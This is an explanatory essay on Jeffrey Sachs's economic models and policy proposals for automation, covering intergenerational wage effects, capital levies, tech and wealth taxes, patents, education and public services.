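# Jeffrey Sachs's policies for automation: redistribution, taxation and public investment

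## Why does Sachs think better machines can make the young poorer?

Jeffrey Sachs is an American economist, University Professor at Columbia University and director of its Center for Sustainable Development. Since 2012 he has argued in technical papers and newspaper essays that robots and intelligent software can raise a country's output while making its young people and later generations poorer. He wants governments to take part of the gain from the machines' owners and use it for those who would otherwise lose, rather than to stop automation.

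The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the rest, which goes to the owners of machines, software, patents and other assets. A machine is a substitute for workers if it lowers demand for their labour, and a complement if it raises that demand. A driverless taxi can be both, because it lowers demand for cab drivers and raises demand for the engineers who design it. Economists have mostly thought that machines benefit workers, because average wages have long grown in line with average output per worker. Sachs doubts that everyone benefits when average wages rise, or that wages will keep pace with output.

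### Who loses

Sachs's answer has widened over the years. In *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012), which he wrote with the Boston University economist Laurence Kotlikoff, young people without skills were the only losers, and skilled workers gained. Skilled workers tend to be older because skills take years to acquire, and older people also own most of the machines, so a gap between skill levels is partly a gap between ages. Among American men, median income at ages 45 to 54 exceeded that at ages 25 to 34 by 4 per cent in 1950 and by 41 per cent in 2011. The figures for women fit less well, as the gap was 15 per cent in 1970 and 11 per cent in 2011.

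By 2015 Sachs expected machines to displace some skilled workers too. His essay *How to Live Happily with Robots* mentions the reading of X-rays and biopsies, legal work and some programming. He concluded that when machines displace expensive professionals, low-paid workers get cheaper services and keep their wages, and that if the displacement spreads over many occupations, each is harmed less. Owners of capital would still gain more than workers.

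Sachs was more pessimistic a year later. In *Smart machines and the future of jobs* (2016), he expected income to move from workers of all types to capitalists, and from the young to the old. He pointed to car manufacturing, where the labour share fell from 57 per cent in 1997 to 47 per cent in 2014. In *The Macroeconomics of AI and the Digital Economy* (2025), ownership had become the main dividing line. The groups he expected AI to hit hard included households without financial wealth and less-skilled workers.

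The latest version of Sachs's argument concerns "capital-biased" technical change, a term from *Early U.S. Evidence of AI Impacts on Jobs in the College-Educated Workforce* (2026), published by the FII Institute, a non-profit foundation with an investment arm. Sachs wrote the study, according to the institute's web page and the cover that the communications firm Prosek Partners (2026) filed with the US Justice Department. Capital-biased change moves income from workers of every skill level to owners, whereas skill-biased change, the standard account of the decades up to about 2010, raises the pay of educated workers relative to everyone else.

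Sachs calls this inference provisional, and he reports no overall collapse so far in graduates' jobs or wages. Much of his evidence also predates generative AI. He cites a fall of about five percentage points in the American labour share, which took place between the mid-1970s and the 2010s. That fall shows a long shift towards capital, but it cannot show what generative AI has added.

A follow-up, the FII Institute's *AI-Led Growth and Jobs in the Emerging and Developing Economies* (2026), limits the claim to rich countries for now. Poorer countries still need many nurses, teachers and builders, whom AI would assist more than replace. But AI would also end low-wage manufacturing as a path to growth.

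### The 2012 model

In every version of the argument, the young person has labour to sell and few assets. Sachs and Kotlikoff put that person into an overlapping-generations model, in which young and old people live side by side, the young work and save, and their savings become the next period's capital. The choice of model matters because, as Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda (2018) note in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, a shift from wages to profits would probably have no major effects in a model with one representative consumer who lives for ever. The shift matters when wage earners and profit earners spend and save differently.

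Machines and unskilled labour make an intermediate good, which skilled labour turns into final output. Each machine's productivity is u.

In the model, everyone lives for two periods. A young person sells one unit of unskilled labour, spends half the wage and saves the other half, partly in machines and partly in training. In old age, they live on what the machines and skills earn, both of which last for one period. Savers divide their money between machines and training so that they expect the same return on each.

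Now raise u. Two forces act on the unskilled wage. Better machines make the intermediate good plentiful, which lowers its value and the value of the labour that goes into it. Against that, workers may become more productive alongside better machines. Sachs and Kotlikoff show that the first force wins, and the wage falls, if

ε_ML > ε_SN / θ

Here ε_ML measures how easily firms can swap machines for unskilled workers, ε_SN how easily they can swap the intermediate good for skilled workers, and θ is the share of output that skilled workers earn. If θ is 0.4 and ε_SN is 1, the unskilled wage falls once ε_ML exceeds 2.5. The condition comes from the paper's equation (3), which omits a factor of (1 − α)/ε_SN, where α is unskilled labour's share in making the intermediate good. Because the factor is positive, the omission changes the size of the effect but not the condition. Skilled wages rise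 in every case.

A lower wage does not necessarily leave the young worse off, because they will also earn more on their savings. According to *The Best of Times, the Worst of Times*, an essay on Sachs's website, the net effect can go either way, depending on how much weight people give to consumption later in life. Sachs and Kotlikoff call a technical advance that leaves people worse off "immiserizing productivity".

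Their worked example makes machines and unskilled workers perfect substitutes, which guarantees that the wage falls. Output is 10 × N^a × S^(1−a), where S is skilled labour and N, the intermediate good, equals unskilled labour plus u times the number of machines. The paper's text gives a as 0.5, but only 0.6 reproduces the published table and the reported 68 per cent labour share, so the figures below use 0.6. In period 3, machines unexpectedly become ten times as productive.

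| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine productivity (u) | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Unskilled wage | 5.10 | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Output | 18.11 | 18.11 | 51.88 | 27.72 | 22.66 |
| Lifetime welfare of those young in the period | 5.76 | 11.22 | 5.70 | 4.58 | 4.58 |

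Output almost triples at first. The people who are old in period 3 own all the machines and skills, so they receive the whole gain plus what the young lose in wages. Their income almost quadruples, and their lifetime welfare, the geometric mean of their consumption in youth and old age, rises to 11.22. The young of period 3 see their wage halve and end up slightly worse off. Everyone from the fourth generation on has a wage of 2.03 and a lifetime welfare of 4.58, which is about 20 per cent below the starting level, although output is a quarter higher than at the start. Unskilled workers' share of output drops from 28 to 9 per cent.

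"Misery" is a strong word for what happens to these later generations. They consume much less in youth (1.02 instead of 2.55) but much more in old age (20.6 instead of 13.0). This is a loss in the example because welfare is measured by an equally weighted geometric mean of consumption in the two periods, which is lower when the same total is split less evenly.

The result is also sensitive to a. With the other numbers unchanged, the paper's equations give a long-run loss of about 44 per cent at a = 0.5, and a gain at any value above two-thirds. The example proves that a pure improvement in technology can hurt nearly everyone who comes after it, but it doesn't estimate how likely that is, and Sachs and Kotlikoff call the model highly stylised. They also show that taxing the old generation's windfall and sharing the proceeds among the young can leave every generation better off than before.

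### When the loss arises

Three years later, in *Robots: Curse or Blessing?* (2015), Sachs, Seth Benzell and Guillermo LaGarda asked when robots do harm and when they help. They define a robot as capital that produces without any labour. Their simplest model has a single good, which traditional firms make with workers and ordinary machines, and robots make alone.

When robots improve, investors move their money out of ordinary machines and into robots. Each worker then has fewer ordinary machines to work with and produces less, so wages fall. This mechanism differs from the one in 2012. The young also get a better return on their savings, which can offset the lower wage. But if a third of traditional firms' output goes to the owners of machines, later generations lose whenever the young save less than half their income. A loss is more likely when the owners' share is larger, because workers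 then depended more on the investment that has moved to robots.

Low saving does harm in this model because the fraction of income that people save is also the weight they give to consumption in old age. People who save little care little about that consumption, so a higher return on their savings is worth too little to them to make up for a lower wage.

A second version of the model adds goods that robots cannot make, such as personal services and the arts. If people readily accept robot-made goods in place of these, workers have no other sector to move into. If people want both, rising incomes create demand for human work, and wages can recover. In one simulation, the young save 30 per cent of their income and robot productivity rises from 1.25 to 2. After a short boom, the standard of living is permanently lower, with wages down by about a fifth.

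The outcome also depends on how much robots improve, because very large improvements reverse the harm that small ones do. In another simulation, robots improve every five periods. The first two improvements each bring a brief boom and then lower welfare than before. After the third, the economy swings between periods in which robots make all of the automatable good and periods in which people find work there again, so people's welfare depends on which kind of period they are born into. The fourth starts growth that continues without limit and benefits all later generations. Sachs and colleagues call this path a "noisy U". The threshold for self-sustaining growth is high. With that simulation's parameters, a unit of capital in robots has to yield more than about 7.6 units a generation later.

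### Does it matter that the young save less?

In his essays, Sachs describes a spiral in which lower wages reduce saving, lower saving leads to fewer machines and skills, and the next generation's wages fall again. If this spiral were the main reason the young become poorer, a country that could borrow abroad should escape it, since foreign savings could pay for the machines that its own young people no longer finance.

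The 2012 example gives the opposite result. One machine does the work of u unskilled workers, so the unskilled wage must equal the return on a machine divided by u. In the long run, the return is 20.3 and u is 10, so the wage is 2.03. If foreign investors supplied machines until the return fell to its old level of 5.10, the wage would fall with it, to 0.51. The young could recover part of the loss by putting all their savings into skills, which would be scarce and very well paid. Even so, by the model's equations, their lifetime welfare would be about 3.2, compared with 4.58 without the foreign investment.

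The published tables also indicate that wages fall because machines become a much cheaper substitute for workers, not because saving shrinks. Sachs and Kotlikoff run a case in which savers foresee the improvement in machines. They save as much as before but buy more machines and less training, and the wage falls straight to 2.03, before saving has fallen. In the case with government transfers, machines rise to 2.15 and skills to 1.75, both well above their starting levels, but the wage is still 2.03. The downward spiral in savings reduces output from 51.88 to 22.66 but doesn't affect wages. The one-good robot model behaves in the same way, and in their 2018 version Sachs and colleagues state that the capital stock has no influence on the wage.

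One case in the 2015 paper does support the spiral. Once robots make all of the automatable good, people work only in the other sector. Their wage then rises and falls with capital, because retirees with more capital income buy more of the things that only people can provide. Robots with foreign owners would help these workers only to the extent that the owners spent their income in the country.

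The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) explains in *2023 Klein Lecture—Capital and Wages* that in the usual production functions more capital raises wages, provided that labour markets are competitive and the extra capital does not change which technologies firms develop and use. He drops the second condition in his own growth model, where a higher saving rate leads firms to automate more. This cuts wages at first and later slows their growth. So the doubt about saving does not depend on the details of Sachs's example. In most of Sachs's cases, too, extra saving by itself would not restore the wage, but an income from the machines helps the young.

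### From the models to a forecast

More schooling might be another solution, but the 2012 model leaves little room for it because everyone starts life unskilled. In *R&D, Structural Transformation, and the Distribution of Income*, Sachs (2019) lets workers choose how long to study. Automation of basic tasks lowers unskilled wages and raises other wages. More people then go to college because the wage gap is wider, and the larger supply of graduates tends to close the gap again. When machines also take over graduate-level tasks, people continue to advanced degrees and the middle group disappears. The labour share falls markedly in both simulations.

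This escape depends on the generous assumption, which Sachs concedes, that everyone in the model can complete an advanced degree. He describes the results as wholly qualitative and leaves the effects across generations for later work.

The chapter's data are more solid. Between 1987 and the mid-2010s, the labour share in American farming, mining, construction and manufacturing fell from 61.7 to 48.9 per cent. In basic business services such as retail and transport, it fell from 66.3 to 60.1 per cent. It rose in professional services and government, where work was harder to automate. Sachs infers that automation had long been shifting income to capital, but that the shift was not visible in the national figures at first because jobs were also moving into sectors where labour kept its share. The pattern fits that explanation but does not rule out the others he lists: monopoly power, weaker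 unions and foreign trade. He presents his preference for the automation explanation as a judgement.

In *The Macroeconomics of AI and the Digital Economy* (January 2025), Sachs goes well beyond any of these models. He expects AI to hold down the earnings of many highly skilled people, including programmers, financial analysts and legal drafters, and thinks real wages are likely to fall in absolute terms at every skill level. He expects owners of shares, patents, equipment and robots to grow richer, while households without such assets fall into relative poverty and, in many cases, absolute poverty. These predictions are about incomes before taxes and transfers, and he adds that free digital services will make standard measures of consumption increasingly incomplete. The prediction that nearly all wages will fall needs support from outside the 2012 model, in which skilled workers always gain.

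Sachs gives two reasons for expecting effects on this scale. Earlier computing technology changed the economy profoundly, and recent AI is already changing science and business, as two Nobel Prizes and the fortunes of technology owners suggest. Neither reason does much to show whether wages will rise or fall. Sachs also quotes Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, but sides with the business consultants who forecast far more.

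Sachs's argument about wages relies on theory, particularly work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. They find that wages are more likely to collapse if automation outpaces capital accumulation, and more likely to rise if automation is gradual and some tasks always remain for people. Sachs adds that a shrinking workforce would also help keep wages up, though it might encourage firms to automate faster.

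Sachs acknowledges that no empirical model of the United States or any other major economy can yet trace the effects of AI across sectors and over time. The consultants' figures mostly count the jobs that AI might affect, and leave out workers' moves into new jobs and the effects on pay and profits. Sachs lists ten features that a proper model would need, including a breakdown of job tasks by whether AI replaces or assists the worker, and a horizon of at least twenty years. In 2019 he had described such a model of the American economy as work in progress.

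## How would he move money from the old to the young?

Sachs and Kotlikoff end their 2012 paper with a remedy. When machines improve, the government takes some of them from the old, keeps them, and pays most of the income from the machines to each new generation of young people. The scheme combines a capital levy, a one-off tax on existing wealth, with a public investment fund.

### The levy and the fund

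In the worked example, machines become ten times as productive in period 3, when the old own 1.13 units of them. The government takes 0.25 units, or 22 per cent. Each unit earns 25.3 in that period, so the government receives 6.32. It spends 0.25 on replacing the machines and pays the remaining 6.07 to the young. It does the same with its machines' earnings in every later period.

The first payment raises the income of the young from 2.53 to 8.60. They save half of it, so the next period begins with far more machines and skills.

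| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines, private and public | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 2.54 | 2.15 |
| Skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 2.01 | 1.75 |
| Unskilled wage | 5.10 | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.14 | 2.16 |
| Payment to the young | 0 | 0 | 6.07 | 5.10 | 5.15 |
| Output | 18.1 | 18.1 | 51.9 | 94 | 81 |
| Lifetime welfare of those young in the period | 5.76 | 10.48 | 19.32 | 16.25 | 16.40 |

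Only the people who are old in period 3 ever pay. Later savers keep the full return on their machines, and the fund's earnings cover every later payment.

The people who pay the levy have a lifetime welfare of 10.48, compared with 5.76 for the generation before them and 11.22 if there were no levy. The scheme is therefore a Pareto improvement (some people gain and nobody loses) over a world in which machines never got better, but not over one in which the government leaves the windfall alone. An older voter would probably make the second comparison.

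The wages and output given here from period 4 onward differ from the published ones. Sachs and Kotlikoff's table for this case repeats the figures from the case without a levy, including a long-run output of 22.66, although the economy now has almost four times as many machines and skills. The table's own stocks and payments imply an output of about 81 and a wage of 2.16. The model requires machines and training to earn equal returns, which those stocks do not quite achieve. If they did, output would be about 77 and the wage 2.03. The paper also puts the levy at 18 per cent of the machines, because it divides 0.25 by the stock of skills, 1.42, instead of the stock of machines.

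On either calculation, the wage stays below half its original level, and the fund provides about 70 per cent of a young person's income.

### Would a government stop at one levy?

In Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, the levy is a surprise. If people expected it, they would invest less in machines and more in training, which the government cannot seize. That shift would be their only response, because the model assumes they always save half their income. The model therefore leaves out the responses that critics of capital levies usually stress, which are saving less and moving wealth elsewhere.

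It is hard for a democracy to tax wealth by surprise. In November 2026 Californians rejected a one-time tax of 5 per cent on most of the wealth of billionaires, which opponents said would drive the wealthy out of the state (Kaplow, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*, 2026). Voters also passed a measure that makes such a tax much harder to enact in future (ABC News, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, 2026). The vote shows that owners can get a long warning of a tax, but it doesn't show how many billionaires would have left, and moving to another state is easier than moving to another country.

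A government could apply the levy to wealth held on a date that has already passed. That would work once, but savers would then have to judge whether the government would do it again, and in the model they have reason to worry. If the government took the same 0.25 units of machines when technology had not improved at all, then by the paper's equations later generations would still gain about 20 per cent in lifetime welfare, and the old who paid would lose about 5 per cent. So a government that cared mostly about future generations would always be tempted to impose another levy. When machines do improve, the old receive a windfall large enough to pay the levy and still be better off.

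The size of the gains depends heavily on the tenfold jump in productivity. If a period lasts about thirty years, the fund's long-run return is close to 11 per cent a year, and the scheme assumes that a government can earn this for ever without spending the capital. With returns that high, a levy of about 2.4 per cent of the machines would be enough to bring later generations back to their original welfare. But the scheme also works with a smaller improvement. If machines only doubled in productivity, the 0.25-unit levy would leave the old at about 6.6 and later generations at about 7.7, both above the original 5.76.

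### A tax that savers expect

In their 2015 paper on robots, Sachs and colleagues replace the surprise levy with a recurring tax. In every period after robots improve, the government taxes retired people's capital income and gives the young a grant equal to the fall in the wage. The young then have the same income as before and save the same amount. Since the same capital now produces more, total output is higher, and the old also have more left after tax.

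The tax rate can be high. In the simulation where robot productivity rises from 1.25 to 2, the wage falls from 0.348 to 0.276 according to the model's equations. The old hold 0.104 units of capital, and each unit earns 1 on top of its replacement cost. Replacing the lost 0.072 of wages therefore takes a tax of about 70 per cent on that income. After tax, a retired person gets back 1.31 for each unit saved, compared with 1.25 before the robots improved. Everyone gains, but by much less than in the 2012 example.

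Savers know about this tax in advance, so it avoids the problem of surprise, but it could still distort the accumulation of capital. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in a paper published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argue that a tax has this effect when it falls on the normal return, which is what an investor needs to make an investment worthwhile. They argue that a tax on rent, which is anything earned above the normal return, does not reduce economic efficiency. In the 2015 model, competition between firms eliminates all rents, so the whole tax falls on normal returns.

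Sachs and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that people save a fixed share of their income whatever the return. The assumption matters less than it might seem, because the return after tax is still higher than it was before the robots improved, so people have at least as much reason to save as they did then. Without the tax, though, the higher return might have encouraged them to save more.

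### When the winners are workers

Different people gain in the other 2015 model, *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, with Sachs as fourth author. The paper studies software instead of robots that work alone. Capital and computer code together produce goods. High-tech workers write code or provide services, while low-tech workers only provide services. The technical advance is that code lasts longer. Programmers benefit at first because they can sell the right to use their code in future as well as now. Eventually, the accumulated code competes with later programmers.

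Lagarda Cuevas's dissertation, *Essays on two contemporary topics through an intergenerational lens* (2017), includes the paper as a chapter. In one of the chapter's simulations, the young save 20 per cent of their income, and the share of code that survives from one period to the next rises from zero to 70 per cent. Workers' pay rises by 11 per cent at first but ends 32 per cent below its starting level. National income rises by 16 per cent, then settles 13 per cent below its starting level.

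Saving matters more to wages here than in the 2012 example. Physical capital makes new code more valuable, so programmers earn less when capital is scarce. Capital becomes scarce because poorer workers save less and because savers buy the rights to old code instead of machines. The capital stock falls by about 65 per cent. If the young save 95 per cent of their income, a share no real country approaches, the same advance raises national income by 18 per cent in the long run.

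People who are old when code becomes durable are hardly affected. The young workers of that time gain 14 per cent in lifetime welfare, while people born much later lose 17 per cent. A levy on the old would therefore not reach the people who gain. The remedy in the paper is to tax the workers who benefit from the boom and save the proceeds. This keeps up the capital stock and provides a fund that can pay workers a basic stipend as their wages fall. The fund is close to the 2012 one, except that the money comes from earnings. The paper does not include a simulation of this policy.

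Even the group of workers that should be taxed can change over time. In another simulation, producing services requires both programmers and low-tech workers. High-tech pay first rises by 29 per cent but ends 14 per cent below its starting level, while low-tech pay dips by 1 per cent but ends 17 per cent above it. Benzell and colleagues therefore call for redistribution tailored to both skill and generation. This would be hard because a government would have to know who was gaining, and for how long, while the boom was still under way.

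They also warn against two simpler policies. One is to make labour scarce to raise its price, for example with a higher minimum wage. Pay may rise for a time, but total earnings can fall, which reduces saving, capital and eventually wages. The argument assumes that everyone has a job at a competitive wage, so it doesn't cover employers who can hold wages down. Free time also has no value in the model, though Sachs himself values it. In *Man and Machine* (Sachs 2017), his slides for a lecture at the London School of Economics, he lists "shared leisure" as one of four kinds of policy that he says automation requires.

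The second policy is to make all code open source, so that anyone may use it for free. To study this, the four economists add a cost of setting up a firm and a stock of free code that every firm receives. They then raise the share of code that survives from zero to 25 per cent. If programmers keep their property rights, high-tech pay ends up 14 per cent higher and low-tech workers also gain. If each period's code instead becomes free to all firms in the next period, programmers have no future rights to sell. Firms use the free code and hire 30 per cent fewer programmers, whose pay falls by a quarter. National income ends 8 per cent below its starting level.

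Open code has one advantage in the model, because savers can invest in machines the money they would have spent on old code. But the loss of programmers' income outweighs this advantage. That result depends on the assumption that only firms pay programmers. The model leaves out public grants for writing free code, which could replace some of the lost income.

### The 2016 list

In his newspaper essay *Smart machines and the future of jobs*, Sachs turns the general idea into policies that an American reader would recognise. He wants to tax rich older shareholders and pay poorer young workers, and he lists several ways to make the payments:

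- a cut in payroll taxes, which are taxes on wages
- free tuition in higher education
- a larger Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the incomes of low earners
- a "reverse" Social Security system, with payments from the old to the young
- a capital grant to every newborn, financed by a wealth tax

The grant to newborns is the closest to the 2012 fund, because it gives young people a share of the capital. Sachs describes it as giving each child a robot, or a financial claim to one. But the child would own the asset and could eventually spend it, whereas the 2012 government keeps its machines and pays out only the earnings. Each generation would need new grants, so the wealth tax would have to continue. Private ownership has the advantage that a later government could not so easily take the capital for other purposes.

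Reverse Social Security resembles the recurring tax in the 2015 paper because both move money from old to young in each period without building up a fund. The paper's result applies here only if the money comes from capital income, since many retired people own little and have gained nothing from better machines.

Payroll tax cuts and the tax credit are further from the models. Both help only people who have jobs. A payroll tax cut is also worth less as wages fall, which is when the young would need it most, while the tax credit is concentrated on people with low pay. The 2012 model doesn't capture these differences, since every young person in it works and earns the same wage. In practice, someone whose job has disappeared would receive a payment from the fund but nothing from a payroll tax cut or the tax credit.

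In the 2012 model, unskilled labour becomes more valuable when there are more skilled workers and less valuable when there are more machines. Free tuition would therefore raise the unskilled wage if it moved savings from machines into training, whereas the fund hardly raises it. However, the benefit would go to those who study, and the essay expects machines to take over more of the work that educated people do.

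Sachs doesn't rank these policies or give a tax rate or cost for any of them. The models support the general principle that the winners can compensate the losers, but they don't show that any of these policies is large enough to do it.

### Why not leave it to families?

In the 2016 essay, Sachs considers whether older people could give some of their gains to their children, and concludes that this would help mainly richer households. The 2012 model cannot represent the difference between richer and poorer households, because all its old people own the same amount and spend everything before they die.

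He took the point further at a conference on beneficial AI in January 2017. His slides, *Robotics, AI, and the Macro-Economy* (Sachs, 2017), published by the Future of Life Institute, describe an economy where the largest gains go to the owners of capital and, through bequests, to their children, while the big losers are the children of the poor and the working class. One chart follows the welfare and bequests of rich and poor families over ten periods.

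Bequests make age a poor guide to who should pay, because they divide families with capital from those without it. Young people lose wages to automation, but only those with wealthy parents eventually inherit the machines and so share in the gain without government help. A tax on all retired people would take money from some who have no windfall, and a payment to all young people would include heirs. An equal payment would still narrow the gap, since it would be worth much more to someone with no inheritance. The capital grant to newborns fits this problem best, because it gives every child some of what only the children of owners would otherwise inherit.

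In the January slides, Sachs proposes taxing capital owners to pay for free skills training and tax credits for lower-wage workers, with "the young" as the beneficiaries. By the London lecture in October, he had changed this to "the young and poor". Between the two, at a seminar held by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he advocated combining taxation and wealth transfer but was uncertain about the best method, according to the initiative's *Redefining Work, Income in the AI Economy* (2017).

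## What would he tax, and what should the money pay for?

In the models, a tax on machines, or on the income from them, funds cash payments to the young. In public, Sachs has called for a wider range of taxes, on technology companies, capital income, patents and large fortunes, and he wants much of the money to go to education, health care and time off work.

### The tech tax

In October 2018 Sachs backed calls for a "tech tax" on the largest technology companies. He told the South China Morning Post, in *‘Tech tax’ needed to stop world becoming a dystopia, warns top economist*, that five companies were worth $3.5 trillion because of "network externalities and information monopolies". A network externality arises when each new user makes a service more useful to all the others, which draws people to the largest network and makes it hard for a rival with a better product to win them over.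 Sachs called the exact form of the tax "debatable".

This is an argument for taxing rent, the part of profit above the normal return. Suppose investors will put $100 into a data centre only if they expect to earn at least $8 a year. One company would earn $20 because it has a captive network, so its rent is $12. Another has many competitors and would earn $10, so its rent is $2.

| Yearly income per $100 invested | Company with a captive network | Company with many competitors |
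|---|---|---|
| Before tax | $20 | $10 |
| After a 50% tax on all of it | $10 | $5 |
| After a 50% tax on the part above $8 | $14 | $9 |

The tax on all capital income leaves the second company with less than $8, so nobody builds its data centre. The tax on rent lets both investments go ahead. It raises $7, compared with $10 from the tax on all capital income, but taxing rent at about 71 per cent would also raise $10 without deterring either investor.

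Sachs asked for both a tax on rent and a wider tax on capital income. In the same interview, he wanted governments to find ways to tax "capital income and IP income", where IP is intellectual property such as patents and software. His reason for the wider tax is that technology is moving income from workers to owners, whether or not the owners have a monopoly. His models support this, since the young can lose in them even though competition leaves no monopoly profit to tax. A tax on rent alone could therefore miss much of the gain he wants to share, but the wider tax discourages some investment.

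Patent income is hard to sort into rent and normal return. If ten research projects cost $10 million each and only one succeeds, bringing in $110 million, that project appears to have made a profit of $100 million. But an investor who paid for all ten made only $10 million. A heavy tax on that project's profit would end such research unless the investor could deduct the cost of the failures.

Sachs gave no rate for the tech tax, but his figure of $3.5 trillion for the companies' combined value allows a rough estimate. If their yearly profits were 5 per cent of that value and were all rent, an extra 20 per cent tax on them would raise $35 billion a year, or a little over $100 for each American. Most of the burden would fall on whoever held the shares when the tax became likely. Share prices reflect expected profits after tax, so they would drop at once, and later buyers would pay less and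 earn an ordinary return. In this respect, a lasting tax on rent resembles the 2012 levy on the old.

### Capital that can leave

Sachs had long worried about tax competition. Tax Research UK's *Tax competition is destroying the social contract and social unrest will follow* (2011) quotes a *Financial Times* column in which he described governments cutting corporate taxes to attract mobile capital from one another, and named Ireland as an offender. The tech tax has a practical advantage here that he did not mention in 2018. France could tax the profits a company makes from French users even if the company moved its patents to Ireland, because it can't move the users.

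Sachs wants an international tax on fortunes, which are more mobile. Cruz (2024) reports that he called for a global wealth tax on the "super-rich" at a forum in Manila, with the proceeds going directly to global public goods such as the fight against climate change and extreme poverty. He gave no rate. The world's billionaires owned about $14.2 trillion that year, so each percentage point of tax would raise at most $142 billion a year. None of this money would go to an American paralegal who lost a job to AI. Sherfinski (2021) reports that three years earlier Sachs wanted taxes on wealth, the rich and companies to pay for "social inclusion", by which he meant services such as health care and child care. He has not explained how to divide the revenue between the two purposes.

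Sachs also has not settled whether to tax robots. In *The Macroeconomics of AI and the Digital Economy*, he asks whether such a tax should raise money for redistribution or lead firms to buy fewer robots and hire more workers. These aims conflict, because a tax that keeps firms from buying robots raises little money. His other statements favour raising revenue. At the 2017 seminar that MIT IDE reported, he recommended welcoming automation and sharing the income from it.

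### Patents and free software

Governments could also limit monopoly profits before anyone earns them. In *How to Live Happily with Robots*, Sachs called for new patent laws to stop "price-gouging" on medicines. By 2018 he had extended the argument to AI. One person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others, so any price above the cost of sharing it excludes people who could have benefited. But if the idea is free, its inventor can't recover the cost of developing it. A patent deals with this by giving the inventor a monopoly, usually for 20 years from the filing date. Sachs called this a "second-best solution", inefficient by design and perhaps also unequal.

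He mentioned three alternatives without choosing among them. One was compulsory licensing, which requires an owner to let others use an invention, normally for a fee. Companies could instead pool their technologies, or governments could force owners to make their technology open source, in which case the owners would receive no fee.

Compulsory open source is hard to reconcile with Sachs's earlier work. *Robots Are Us*, which he co-wrote with Benzell and colleagues three years before, found that making all code free could lower both programmers' pay and national income. Its abstract warns that such "blunt policies" can make matters worse. This objection is weaker against compulsory licensing, because programmers would keep part of their reward, and it would also be weaker if governments paid for the programming. Sachs did say that AI would need much more "non-profit directed activity", but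 publicly funded software would also need tax revenue.

Sachs hopes to give AI to the poorest countries for free, on the grounds that its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, is "effectively zero". That is nearly true of copying a program, but running a large AI model takes chips and electricity every time someone uses it, so a poor country with a free licence would still have to pay for the computing. Sachs himself described a boom in data centres, and the bigger power grid they require, in a December 2025 interview with Adam Taggart, the host of Thoughtful Money, transcribed in Buyside Digest's *Jeffrey Sachs*.

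### Can education keep up?

Education is the oldest item on Sachs's spending list. His case for it comes from the twentieth century, when machines took over farm and factory work and Americans stayed in school longer. In *Smart machines and the future of jobs*, he argues that the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers stayed fairly stable as long as the supply of skilled workers kept pace with demand. After about 1980 the supply fell behind, and graduates' pay rose further above that of other workers.

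Sachs therefore recommended more schooling. In 2015 he thought a bachelor's degree was probably the minimum for a reasonable chance of stable middle-class work, and only about a third of Americans had one by their late twenties. For other young people he recommended German-style apprenticeships, citing Germany's success in moving the young from school into work. He expected adults to need training throughout their lives because they would change jobs more often.

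All this assumes that machines leave enough skilled work for the newly trained, which Sachs has doubted since at least January 2017. His slides for the conference on beneficial AI chart the shares of income going to labour, physical capital and human capital (people's skills and education). He calls a decisive shift against both labour and human capital by 2050 "one realistic possibility". The same slides propose free tuition for skills training, but if the 2050 chart is right, students would spend years acquiring skills that pay less and less.

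He has since changed what he wants people to learn. In his London lecture that October, Sachs said that people should train in "humanism", which he called humanity's main comparative advantage, rather than in science and engineering. At a conference in Riyadh in October 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Scholar Jeffrey Sachs*, he wanted education to aim at flexibility and quality of life instead of specific skills because, he said, Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, can learn in about three hours what takes years to teach a person. Yet in the FII Institute's *AI and the World Economy*, an opinion piece from the same year, he named computer coding as a skill that led to good jobs. By January 2025 he had listed coding among the tasks that AI would take over.

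The *Remote Labor Index* is better evidence than Optimus of how fast a skill can lose its protection from automation. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5 per cent of projects. On 9 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that its model Claude Fable 5.2, run at high effort, had scored 41.3 per cent. Someone who began a two-year course in such work when the index appeared would still have had about a year left.

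The agents fell short on most of the projects. The index covers only work that people can do remotely, and it measures the quality of that work, not hiring or pay. Sachs's 2015 list of growing occupations included nursing and personal care for an ageing population, as well as the design and operation of smart systems. His case for training is now much stronger for care work and hands-on apprenticeships than for digital skills. But if many displaced workers moved into these jobs at once, pay could fall unless governments also spent more on care.

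Sachs wants both workers and technology to change. In his London slides, he calls for the "promotion of human-machine complementarities", meaning machines that make people's work more valuable. The 2025 paper raises the question of whether governments should encourage AI of that kind. Neither source specifies a subsidy, tax or rule for doing so.

### Services for people between jobs

Some of Sachs's proposals do not depend on anyone finding work. Many Americans get health insurance through an employer, so losing a job can mean losing cover and income at the same time. In 2016 he wanted health care and other benefits to "follow workers, not jobs". By December 2025 he had gone further. In the interview with Taggart, transcribed by Buyside Digest, he said that everyone should get good education and health care as a matter of citizenship, without paying for them out of their own spending money.

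He calls this predistribution. It reaches people whom a payroll tax cut or a tax credit for workers would miss, and it would still be useful if forecasts about particular occupations were wrong. But a family with free health care and no earnings still has to pay the rent, so the 2024 opinion piece proposes transfer payments alongside public services.

In 2015 he also recommended profit-sharing within companies and stronger unions, which would share profits without a tax. Workers can bargain for part of a company's economic rent without making the business unprofitable, but if there is no rent, higher pay may speed up automation. Either way, the benefit goes to people who still have jobs.

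### Less work

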